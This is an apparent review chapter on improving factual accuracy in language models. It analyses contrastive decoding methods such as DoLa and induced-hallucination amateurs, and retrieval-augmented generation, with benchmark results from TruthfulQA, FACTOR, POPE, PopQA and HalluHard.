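TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. In the multiple-choice version, MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one, and MC2 is the share of probability that falls on true answers. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answer, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative.

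FACTOR tests longer text. Each item has a passage from a news article or Wikipedia and four possible continuations, only one of them factually correct. The score is the share of items on which the correct continuation ranks first.

The table gives the multiple-choice results as percentages, along with accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. "Two models" means contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the amateur.

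| Expert and method | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, ordinary | 25.6 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 10.8 |
| 7B, DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 10.5 |
| 13B, ordinary | 28.3 | 43.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 16.7 |
| 13B, two models | 24.4 | 41.0 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 9.1 |
| 13B, DoLa | 28.9 | 64.9 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 18.0 |
| 33B, ordinary | 31.7 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 33.8 |
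| 33B, two models | 33.0 | 51.8 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 28.4 |
| 33B, DoLa | 30.5 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| 65B, ordinary | 30.8 | 46.9 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 51.2 |
| 65B, two models | 29.3 | 47.0 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 44.0 |
| 65B, DoLa | 31.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 54.0 |

DoLa's gains of 13 to 23 points on MC2 deserve less weight than their size suggests. MC2 is a share of probability, but Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax that turns the contrastive scores into probabilities, because the results were better without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B scored 52.2%, so half of its 23-point gain comes from leaving it out. MC1, which depends only on which answer ranks first, rose by 6.6 points for the smallest model, but for the others the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6, or five questions.

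The FACTOR results are more convincing. DoLa improved all eight scores, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. It also raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.0 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. But the method seems to need a reasonably large model. With GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, accuracy on FACTOR news fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

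### When a higher truth score means more refusals

The open-ended results show that a truth score can be misleading on its own. TruthfulQA's standard prompt explicitly allows the model to reply "I have no comment", which the judge generally counts as true but uninformative. A model that always gave this reply would score 100% for truth.

The last column of the table shows true answers minus refusals, which approximates how often the model stated something true. This assumes that every refusal counted as true.

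| Expert and method | True | Informative | Refusals | True minus refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, greedy | 30.4% | 96.3% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| 7B, DoLa | 42.1% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 41.5% |
| 13B, greedy | 38.8% | 93.6% | 6.7% | 32.1% |
| 13B, two models | 55.3% | 80.2% | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| 13B, DoLa | 48.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% | 46.7% |
| 33B, greedy | 62.5% | 69.0% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| 33B, two models | 81.5% | 45.0% | 62.7% | 18.8% |
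| 33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 8.2% | 48.2% |
| 65B, greedy | 50.2% | 84.5% | 19.1% | 31.1% |
| 65B, two models | 75.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 49.5% |

For LLaMA-33B, contrast with the smaller model raised the share of answers scored as true, which includes refusals, from 62.5% to 81.5%. But refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7%, and the share of questions on which the model stated something true fell from about 24% to 19%. False answers fell faster, from 37.5% to 18.5%, so the true share of the questions it did answer rose from roughly 39% to 50%. That could be useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

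Chuang and colleagues also report the share of answers that were both true and informative, which appears to rise from 31.7% to 36.7% with this contrast. The two figures don't seem comparable. The 36.7% is the product of the separate shares of true and informative answers (81.5% × 45.0%), and the combined figures for the other two-model contrasts are also such products. The figures for greedy decoding and DoLa are lower than such products and seem to come from counting the individual answers that were both true and informative. For those two methods, nearly every uninformative answer was also true, so the combined share is close to the true share minus the uninformative share. The same subtraction gives about 27% for the two-model contrast with LLaMA-33B, which is below the 31.7% for greedy decoding.

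Chuang and colleagues suspect that the contrast amplified the refusals because the prompt mentions "I have no comment" and LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than LLaMA-7B. If so, the contrast worked as intended by strengthening something the expert had learned better than the amateur, but in this case that was how to follow the prompt rather than facts.

LLaMA-7B was also probably too strong an amateur, as a model of that size was in O'Brien and Lewis's mathematics tests. Chuang and colleagues tried smaller amateurs from related model families on GSM8K. An amateur of 1.3 billion parameters generally gave better results than LLaMA-7B, but only LLaMA-33B did better with it than with ordinary decoding. A smaller amateur might also have changed the number of refusals on TruthfulQA.

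DoLa had the opposite effect on LLaMA-33B. The truth score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while the share of questions answered with a true statement doubled to 48%. Much of this came from answering questions that the model would otherwise have declined, and some of the new answers were wrong. For a question about the effects of red shoes, greedy decoding produced "I have no comment", while DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide. The evidence from LLaMA-7B is clearer, because that model rarely declined to answer with either method and its share of true statements still rose from about 28% to 42%.

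### Better reasoning, slightly worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis used a better-chosen amateur of 1.5 billion parameters but still found no benefit for factual recall. They tested LLaMA-65B with a contrast strength of 0.5, which had improved its mathematics. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

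Marking errors do not explain the loss on TriviaQA. O'Brien and Lewis inspected 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that 49 of the ordinary answers and 46 of the contrastive ones were correct. Extrapolating from these samples gave accuracies of 85.8% and 83.7%, so a gap of about two points remained.

Obvious blindness is one likely explanation for the drop in accuracy, since small models can also answer many trivia questions. Accuracy fell by only about two points, so the effect must have been limited.

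Contrast improved results on mathematics problems, but it no longer helped consistently when O'Brien and Lewis removed the worked reasoning from the example solutions in the prompt. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, it reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but increased arithmetic mistakes from 4 to 8. These are small differences in a small sample. In a larger comparison, solutions generated with contrast copied less of the question's wording. Discouraging such copying could plausibly improve a chain of reasoning, but it has no obvious benefit for recalling facts such as who wrote a book.

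This also fits the mixed results on questions that combine recall and reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, the contrast lowered accuracy for all four LLaMA sizes, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. On StrategyQA, it raised accuracy by 2.0 points for the largest model but lowered it slightly for two of the three smaller ones.

### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

If ordinary small models don't make the factual errors that contrast is meant to remove, a developer can build an amateur that does. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, make a copy of the expert less factual, typically by fine-tuning it on false statements or by using special prompts. During decoding, they subtract the copy's predictions from the original's. Because the copy shares the expert's vocabulary and most of its behavior, the difference should reflect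 factual errors more than style or fluency.

The formula for adjustable contrast strength applies here. In an invented example, the original model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.4, while the copy trained to hallucinate gives them 0.8 and 0.1. At α = 1, the weights are 0.5² / 0.8 = 0.31 for Sydney and 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for Canberra, so Canberra now ranks well above Sydney.

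Like any amateur, the copy must exaggerate the expert's own mistakes. If fine-tuning only teaches it to write "Perth" in place of every capital, subtracting its predictions will suppress Perth but leave the expert's wrong answer, Sydney, ahead. If the copy also becomes more confident of some correct answers, the subtraction will push those down too. How well the method works therefore depends largely on the false training data.

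Later work tries to avoid collecting such data. *HICD* (2025) induces errors by spreading out the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. *DHI* (2026) changes the training objective to produce a hallucinating model from ordinary factual data. Both still assume that induced errors resemble the model's natural ones.

### Tests on newer models

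On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa's contrast almost disappears. *PruneCD* (2025) measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens. The average was 11.75 for the early-layer predictions that DoLa used and 1.37 for the full model's. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a perfectly even distribution would have an entropy of about 11.76, assuming natural logarithms. The early layers therefore gave almost every token the same probability. Subtracting the same amount from every log-probability doesn't change the ranking, so DoLa will mostly choose the same tokens as greedy decoding.

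DoLa's selection rule makes this problem worse. It picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, and a flat distribution differs greatly from a confident one, so it tends to pick a layer that favors no particular token. *PruneCD* instead removes several layers and runs the rest to the end, which gives weaker but still informative predictions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the early exit but uses attention to choose the layer.

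Confident errors are harder still to correct. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of open models, each a chat version and the same model before post-training, on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these answers as their counterparts. They then tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including DoLa. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while preserving at least 97% of the correct answers.

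For contrastive methods, this follows almost directly from the plausibility constraint. At most positions in such confident answers, the constraint leaves only one token to choose from, so the contrast cannot change the choice, whichever amateur model is used.

Huang and colleagues also found that in Mistral-7B, confident answers settled in roughly the last 15% of layers whether they were right or wrong, and the two groups followed very similar paths up to that point. An answer's late appearance therefore gives little indication that it is true, and DoLa will promote a misconception that appears as late as a fact would.

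In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) found that the earlier gains in mathematics did not clearly reappear with newer models either. Greedy decoding with Qwen3-8B solved 90.7% of GSM8K problems. Contrast with Qwen3-0.6B gave 89.3%, and with Qwen3-1.7B 88.6%. DoLa gave 89.8% or 90.8%, depending on the repetition penalty. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so these results are consistent with little or no effect. Qwen3-8B's high baseline left less room for improvement, but Qwen3-1.7B started at 72.5% and gained only 0.8 points from contrast.

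Zheng and Li's TruthfulQA results for DoLa are hard to trust. With Qwen3-8B, MC1 rose from 28% to 88% while MC2 fell from 81% to 17%. A method that ranks the best true answer first on 88% of questions should not leave only 17% of the probability on true answers. A scoring problem seems more likely than Zheng and Li's suggestion that DoLa focuses too narrowly on factual cues. The plausibility constraint can give an entire answer a score of minus infinity because of one improbable token, which may leave several answers tied. Chuang and colleagues avoided this by using −1000 instead.

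### Whether the contrast causes the gains

DoLa's largest gain, on TruthfulQA's MC2, depends surprisingly little on which layer is contrasted with the final one. The gain may therefore have a different cause from the one that motivated the method, which was meant to work by finding the layer just before a fact appears. Chuang and colleagues tried contrasting the final layer with layer 0 alone, the word embedding. Layer 0 comes before any processing, so its prediction depends only on the latest token and cannot contain a half-formed answer. Yet this contrast raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.8% for DoLa. For the three larger models, it came within 1.0 to 2.6 points of DoLa.

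Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for random layers. They combined the contrast with a step that extends trends in token probabilities beyond the final layer. LLaMA-7B still reached 56.7% on MC2 with a randomly chosen amateur layer, compared with 48.4% when it used the extra step without contrast. The extra step therefore accounts for part of the gain, but contrast with an arbitrary layer seems to supply much of the rest.

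On FACTOR, by contrast, the choice of layer matters. Choosing the layer at random lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy on news from 61.1% to 53.8%, while DoLa raised it to 62.5%. These results therefore support Chuang and colleagues' explanation better than the TruthfulQA results do.

The most thorough controls come from studies of models that answer questions about images. There, the amateur is usually the same model with a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the least informative parts of it. With a damaged input, the model should rely more on guesswork, so subtracting the resulting predictions should remove mentions of objects that are not in the picture.

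Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined results on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the correct answer is "yes" half the time. On one subset, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time and was right on 87.1% of questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised these figures to 46.4% and 88.6%. On another subset, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%, and visual contrastive decoding raised that share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

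The damaged images had mostly made the amateur answer "no", so subtracting its predictions pushed the answers towards "yes", whatever the picture showed. Yin and colleagues then tried two tricks unrelated to hallucination. Adding a request to answer "yes" if possible raised accuracy on the first subset to 87.6%. Changing close decisions to "yes" raised it to 89.6%, more than the contrast had achieved.

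When answers were sampled, the plausibility constraint explained much of the gain from visual contrastive decoding. If a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, ordinary sampling picks the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the constraint rules out "yes" because its probability is below the 9.12% threshold, so the model always answers "no". Across three models and three sets of questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while full visual contrastive decoding raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. On average, the constraint accounted for about 70% of the gain. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the constraint, which overstates some of their own results.

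*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to newer models and to image descriptions. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
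| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. The constraint alone also beat both contrastive methods on the two newer models, though self-introspective decoding beat it on LLaVA. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar average and spread. On LLaVA, the error rate was 51.4% with noise and 57.2% with the visual contrast it replaced. For self-introspective decoding, noise and contrast performed almost equally.

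They also tested whether the adjustment distinguishes false "yes" answers from correct ones on POPE. For visual contrastive decoding, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, and the contrast pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Adding the best single constant to every question gave 86.9% accuracy, better than greedy decoding and all three contrastive methods they tested. This seems to be because the amateur still detects most of the objects, and information present in both versions largely cancels out in the subtraction.

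These findings apply only partly to text. A bias towards "yes" can raise a score on POPE because its questions have only two possible answers, while most questions in ordinary use have many. The image methods also damage the input, while DoLa and the two-model contrast leave it intact. But LLaMA-33B's refusals on TruthfulQA are a close parallel, because there too the contrast favoured one kind of reply, which raised the truth score.

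The constraint cannot explain DoLa's gains on open-ended TruthfulQA or GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for these tests, and the most probable token always passes the constraint, so applying the constraint alone would not have changed the answers. Adding random noise of the same size as DoLa's adjustment would be a better control for these results.

In *Delta*, Huang and Chen (2025) tested contrastive decoding on text, using sampling. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full prompt and with 70% of its tokens masked, then contrasted the two predictions at α = 0.3. The table gives the share of exact matches on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries.

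| Question set | Sampling | Sampling with contrast | Greedy | Greedy with contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 35.4% | 43.2% | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| Natural Questions | 9.3% | 11.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |

The contrast appears to help on both sets under sampling, but the gain disappears under greedy decoding. Huang and Chen class these two sets as having supporting context, so they may not be strictly closed-book tests. MMLU and CommonsenseQA supply no context, and the contrast lowered accuracy on both by about 0.3 points. But it raised the score by 3.0 points under greedy decoding on the first version of SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

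Huang and Chen did not test the constraint alone, so its share of the gain under sampling is unknown. The comparison with greedy decoding matters more for choosing a decoding method for short factual answers. On TriviaQA, switching from sampling to greedy decoding added 12.9 points, while adding the contrast to sampling added 7.8.

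## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation can supply facts that a model never learned or that have changed since its training. The gains can be large, but they depend on the system finding the right passage and on the model using it.

### One question through the pipeline

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, includes the question "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song". The answer, Tommy Morgan, is in his Wikipedia article, but it is hard to recall, since Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong without search.

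A typical system handles the question in six steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a program splits the library into short passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. An encoder, a language model that outputs numbers instead of text, converts each passage into an embedding. This is a list of several hundred numbers that reflects the passage's meaning. The program stores the embeddings in an index.
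3. When the question arrives, an encoder converts it into an embedding of the same length.
4. The program ranks the passages by the dot product of their embeddings with the question's. That is, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
5. It places the top few passages in the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
6. The model generates an answer and, if the prompt asks for it, cites the passages.

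In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers, and the question's embedding is (2, 1). The weights are the softmax of the dot products.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tommy Morgan's career | (3, 1) | 7 | 70.5% |
| Mike Post, who co-wrote the theme | (2, 2) | 6 | 25.9% |
| History of the harmonica | (1, 2) | 4 | 3.5% |

Splitting the library into passages can separate a fact from its subject. If one passage introduces Tommy Morgan and the next begins "He also played on", the second passage contains the fact but not his name. Overlapping the passages or splitting at paragraph breaks reduces this problem. Longer passages also help, but they bring in more irrelevant text.

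BM25, an older alternative to embeddings, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Lewis and colleagues found that it did much worse than embeddings on Google queries, with 31.8% exact matches compared with 44.0%. But it did slightly better on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, perhaps because those claims name the people and things they are about. Some systems combine the two rankings.

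### The original formulation

In the original version, the generator never read all the retrieved passages together. Lewis and colleagues ran it once for each passage and averaged the predictions, using the retriever's weights. They tried two ways of averaging. RAG-Sequence averages over whole answers:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token averages anew for every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

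Here x is the question, y is the answer with tokens yᵢ, and z runs over the retrieved passages, usually five or ten. The weight p(z | x) is proportional to the exponential of the dot product, as in the table above.

The order of the sum and the product matters. Suppose the system retrieves two passages with equal weight, one supporting the answer "Tommy Morgan" and the other "Mike Post". Given either passage, the model assigns a probability of 90% to that passage's first name and 90% to its surname, leaving 10% in each case for the name from the other passage.

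| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tommy Morgan | 41% | 25% |
| Mike Post | 41% | 25% |
| Tommy Post | 9% | 25% |
| Mike Morgan | 9% | 25% |

RAG-Token makes the two nonexistent people as probable as the real ones. The effect would be weaker in a real model, where the probability of each surname also depends on the first name. RAG-Token's ability to use a different passage for each token is useful when an answer needs facts from several passages. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage for *A Farewell to Arms* and on another for *The Sun Also Rises*.

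Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together on pairs of questions and answers. They did not need labels marking the right passage for each question, because training raises the weight of any passage that makes the correct answer more probable. However, the retriever they started with came from earlier work that had used such labels.

RAG-Sequence, which has a generator with 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% of the Google queries correctly, compared with 34.5% for T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. The generator could also use knowledge stored in its parameters, and was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

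Replacing the documents the system searched changed its answers without further training. Lewis and colleagues asked it who held 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system named the right person for 70% of the 2016 questions and 68% of the 2018 questions. With the other year's copy, it did so for 12% and 4%. This is good evidence that the answers came mainly from the documents, so outdated documents will produce outdated answers.

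### Longer prompts and repeated searches

Most current systems skip the weighted sum and place all the passages in one prompt. The retrieval scores then determine only which passages are included, and the model's attention determines how much each passage affects each token. This works with any language model, including those available only through an API, and it lets the model combine facts from different passages. But no explicit weight limits the influence of a poor passage once it is in the prompt.

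Many assistants also decide when to search. The model writes a query, reads the results and either answers or searches again. Repeated searching suits questions that a single search cannot answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The model must first identify the series' creator, then look up that person's films and compare their dates.

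The 15 models in the search test averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Searching more often did not make a model more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, with 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast got 67.3% with 4.7.

### How much retrieval adds

Three question sets are common in tests of retrieval: Natural Questions (the Google queries mentioned above, with answers from Wikipedia), TriviaQA and PopQA. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created PopQA to include obscure subjects, because they found that Natural Questions mostly covers well-known ones.

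PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions built from facts drawn at random from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Each fact joins a subject to an answer through one of 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth, and a template for each relationship turns the fact into a question. The subject's monthly Wikipedia page views serve as a measure of its popularity.

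Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on all three sets in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The table shows the models' accuracy with ordinary decoding, measured by matching their output against the reference answers.

| Model and passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B, none | 15.6% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
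| Qwen3.5-2B, five | 51.8% | 69.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ten | 52.4% | 71.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 29.6% | 57.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, five | 55.0% | 72.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ten | 57.2% | 74.3% | 52.1% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B), none | 39.1% | 69.1% | 37.2% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B), five | 57.9% | 75.2% | 50.9% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B), ten | 59.6% | 76.7% | 51.9% |

Retrieval helped in every case, and the gains were largest where the model scored lowest without it. On TriviaQA, ten retrieved passages raised the smallest model's score by 39 points and the largest model's by fewer than 8. On every question set, the smallest model with ten passages scored higher than the largest with none. For questions like these, adding a search index looks like a better choice than using a bigger model.

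With retrieved passages, the three models scored within 1.5 points of one another on PopQA, although their closed-book scores had differed by almost 19. Most likely, the quality of the passages limited all three. If a fact is obscure and the passages don't contain it, a somewhat larger model will rarely answer correctly either. Increasing the number of passages from five to ten added at most 2.2 points on any dataset.

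### Earlier evidence on rare facts and dialogue

Mallen and colleagues had found the same pattern with older models. On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 16% correctly and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Larger models mainly recalled more facts about popular subjects. With one retrieved paragraph, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model did better on the less popular subjects than GPT-3 did without retrieval.

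Across all of PopQA, adding the top retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, a net gain in accuracy of about 7 points.

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) tested retrieval in dialogue, where search is harder because the system has to work out from several turns of chat which facts would be useful. Shuster, Poff and colleagues rated 100 replies from each system on topics absent from its training data, and counted a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was factually wrong. The base model throughout was BART, the same 400-million-parameter generator that Lewis and colleagues used. Fusion-in-Decoder, in the last two rows, encodes each passage separately but uses all of them to generate the reply.

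| System | Passages | Hallucinated | Engaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The drop from 68% is far too large to be chance, even though only 100 replies were rated and the raters came from the laboratory that built the systems. The smaller differences are less certain, but one would expect RAG-Token's higher rate, since the method can mix passages within a sentence. Some replies also became less engaging, partly because they stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

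In one of Shuster and colleagues' examples, BART alone generated the claims that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, Fusion-in-Decoder's output had the correct birth year, 1977, but described Henry as the current manager of Monaco. That description was faithful to the researchers' copy of Wikipedia and true when they collected it, but it was no longer factual by the time they published.

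### Leading models with and without search

Search now brings the best models close to the maximum score on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

Closed-book scores are much lower. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) corrected and balanced the benchmark to make *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted. The comparison with the 95.1% is rough because the questions and the measure both differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

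Cheng and colleagues also used different questions for their closed-book and search tests, and chose both sets to be hard. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% closed-book and from 60.0% to 83.8% with search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% with search. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the closed-book questions and 22.5% of the search questions. As with the small models, search seems to make up for much of the difference in the models' stored knowledge.

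One direct comparison used earlier Gemini models on one group of the search questions. These questions replace a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon, so the model must identify the person before it can look up the answer. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it, a modest gain for a tool that should suit the task.

*HalluHard* has the best paired figures for strong models on long answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each one, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The assistant must cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. A model judge looks up the source, reads it in full where possible, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge counts replies that contain at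 least one invented package, function or argument.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

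Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance. The rates overstate how often the models said something false, because they also count true claims with bad citations. They also come from questions that Fan and colleagues designed to be difficult, and newer models have replaced both of these. Still, the results contrast sharply with those on SimpleQA. A search engine can usually settle a question with a one-word answer, but it leaves much more room for error in a detailed explanation with a dozen claims.

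### When the passages don't contain the answer

The simplest failure is that the search finds nothing useful. The library may lack the fact, or the question and the passage may describe it in very different words. In Mallen and colleagues' test, the top paragraph contained the answer for only 42% of the questions. Their breakdown implies that when GPT-3 answered wrongly with retrieval, the paragraph lacked the answer about nine times out of ten. A better retriever would have helped that system much more than a better reader.

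A passage can also be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports some plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

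The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to a real question without being given the answer. For the same reason, a passage that states a falsehood can be sufficient, so the label doesn't show whether the resulting answer will be true.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether a context was sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then applied it to three question sets. In one of them, Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts, only 44.6% of the questions had sufficient context, even though the dataset supplies the passages.

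Ideally, a model would decline to answer when the context is insufficient and it doesn't know the answer itself. But adding passages made models decline less often:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decrease is desirable, since a model should answer once it has the information. The wording of the prompt likely also contributed to Gemini's 100% probability, because a model that strong must have known some of the answers. More worryingly, when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions requiring several facts. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of passages makes models more confident.

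But refusing every question with insufficient context would be too strict, because the strongest models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Often the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right, and in some cases the context had been mislabeled as insufficient.

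Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. A simple statistical model uses both to predict the risk of error, and the system declines to answer when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold. This raised accuracy on the questions the system still answered by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The label did not help Gemma 2 on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less reliably, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

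### Distracting passages and ignored ones

Adding passages raises the chance that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds distracting text. In Shuster and colleagues' ratings, increasing the number of passages from 5 to 25 raised Fusion-in-Decoder's hallucination rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. With RAG-Token, using 25 passages improved standard automatic scores for word overlap with the human reply, but raters found more errors.

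The newer models that Li, Khondaker and colleagues tested gained slightly from five additional passages, so additional passages do not always cause harm. The effect probably depends on how well the model filters the passages and how misleading they are. A passage about a different Tommy Morgan is more likely to cause an error than one about gardening, and passages that contradict each other are even harder to handle.

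A model may also fail to use a passage that contains the answer. Mallen and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-3 did this on about 16% of the questions where the top paragraph included the answer. In Joren and colleagues' tests, the larger models did well when the context was sufficient, but their remaining errors were mostly wrong answers rather than refusals. Smaller models such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often failed even with sufficient context.

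Some of these failures are reasoning errors, where the model may find the facts but combine them incorrectly or make an arithmetic mistake. Others only look like failures, because the model follows a passage that disagrees with the reference answer. In the remaining cases, the model may be relying on its parametric knowledge instead of the passage. A decoding rule is most likely to help in these cases, since the right answer is already in the prompt and only needs more weight.

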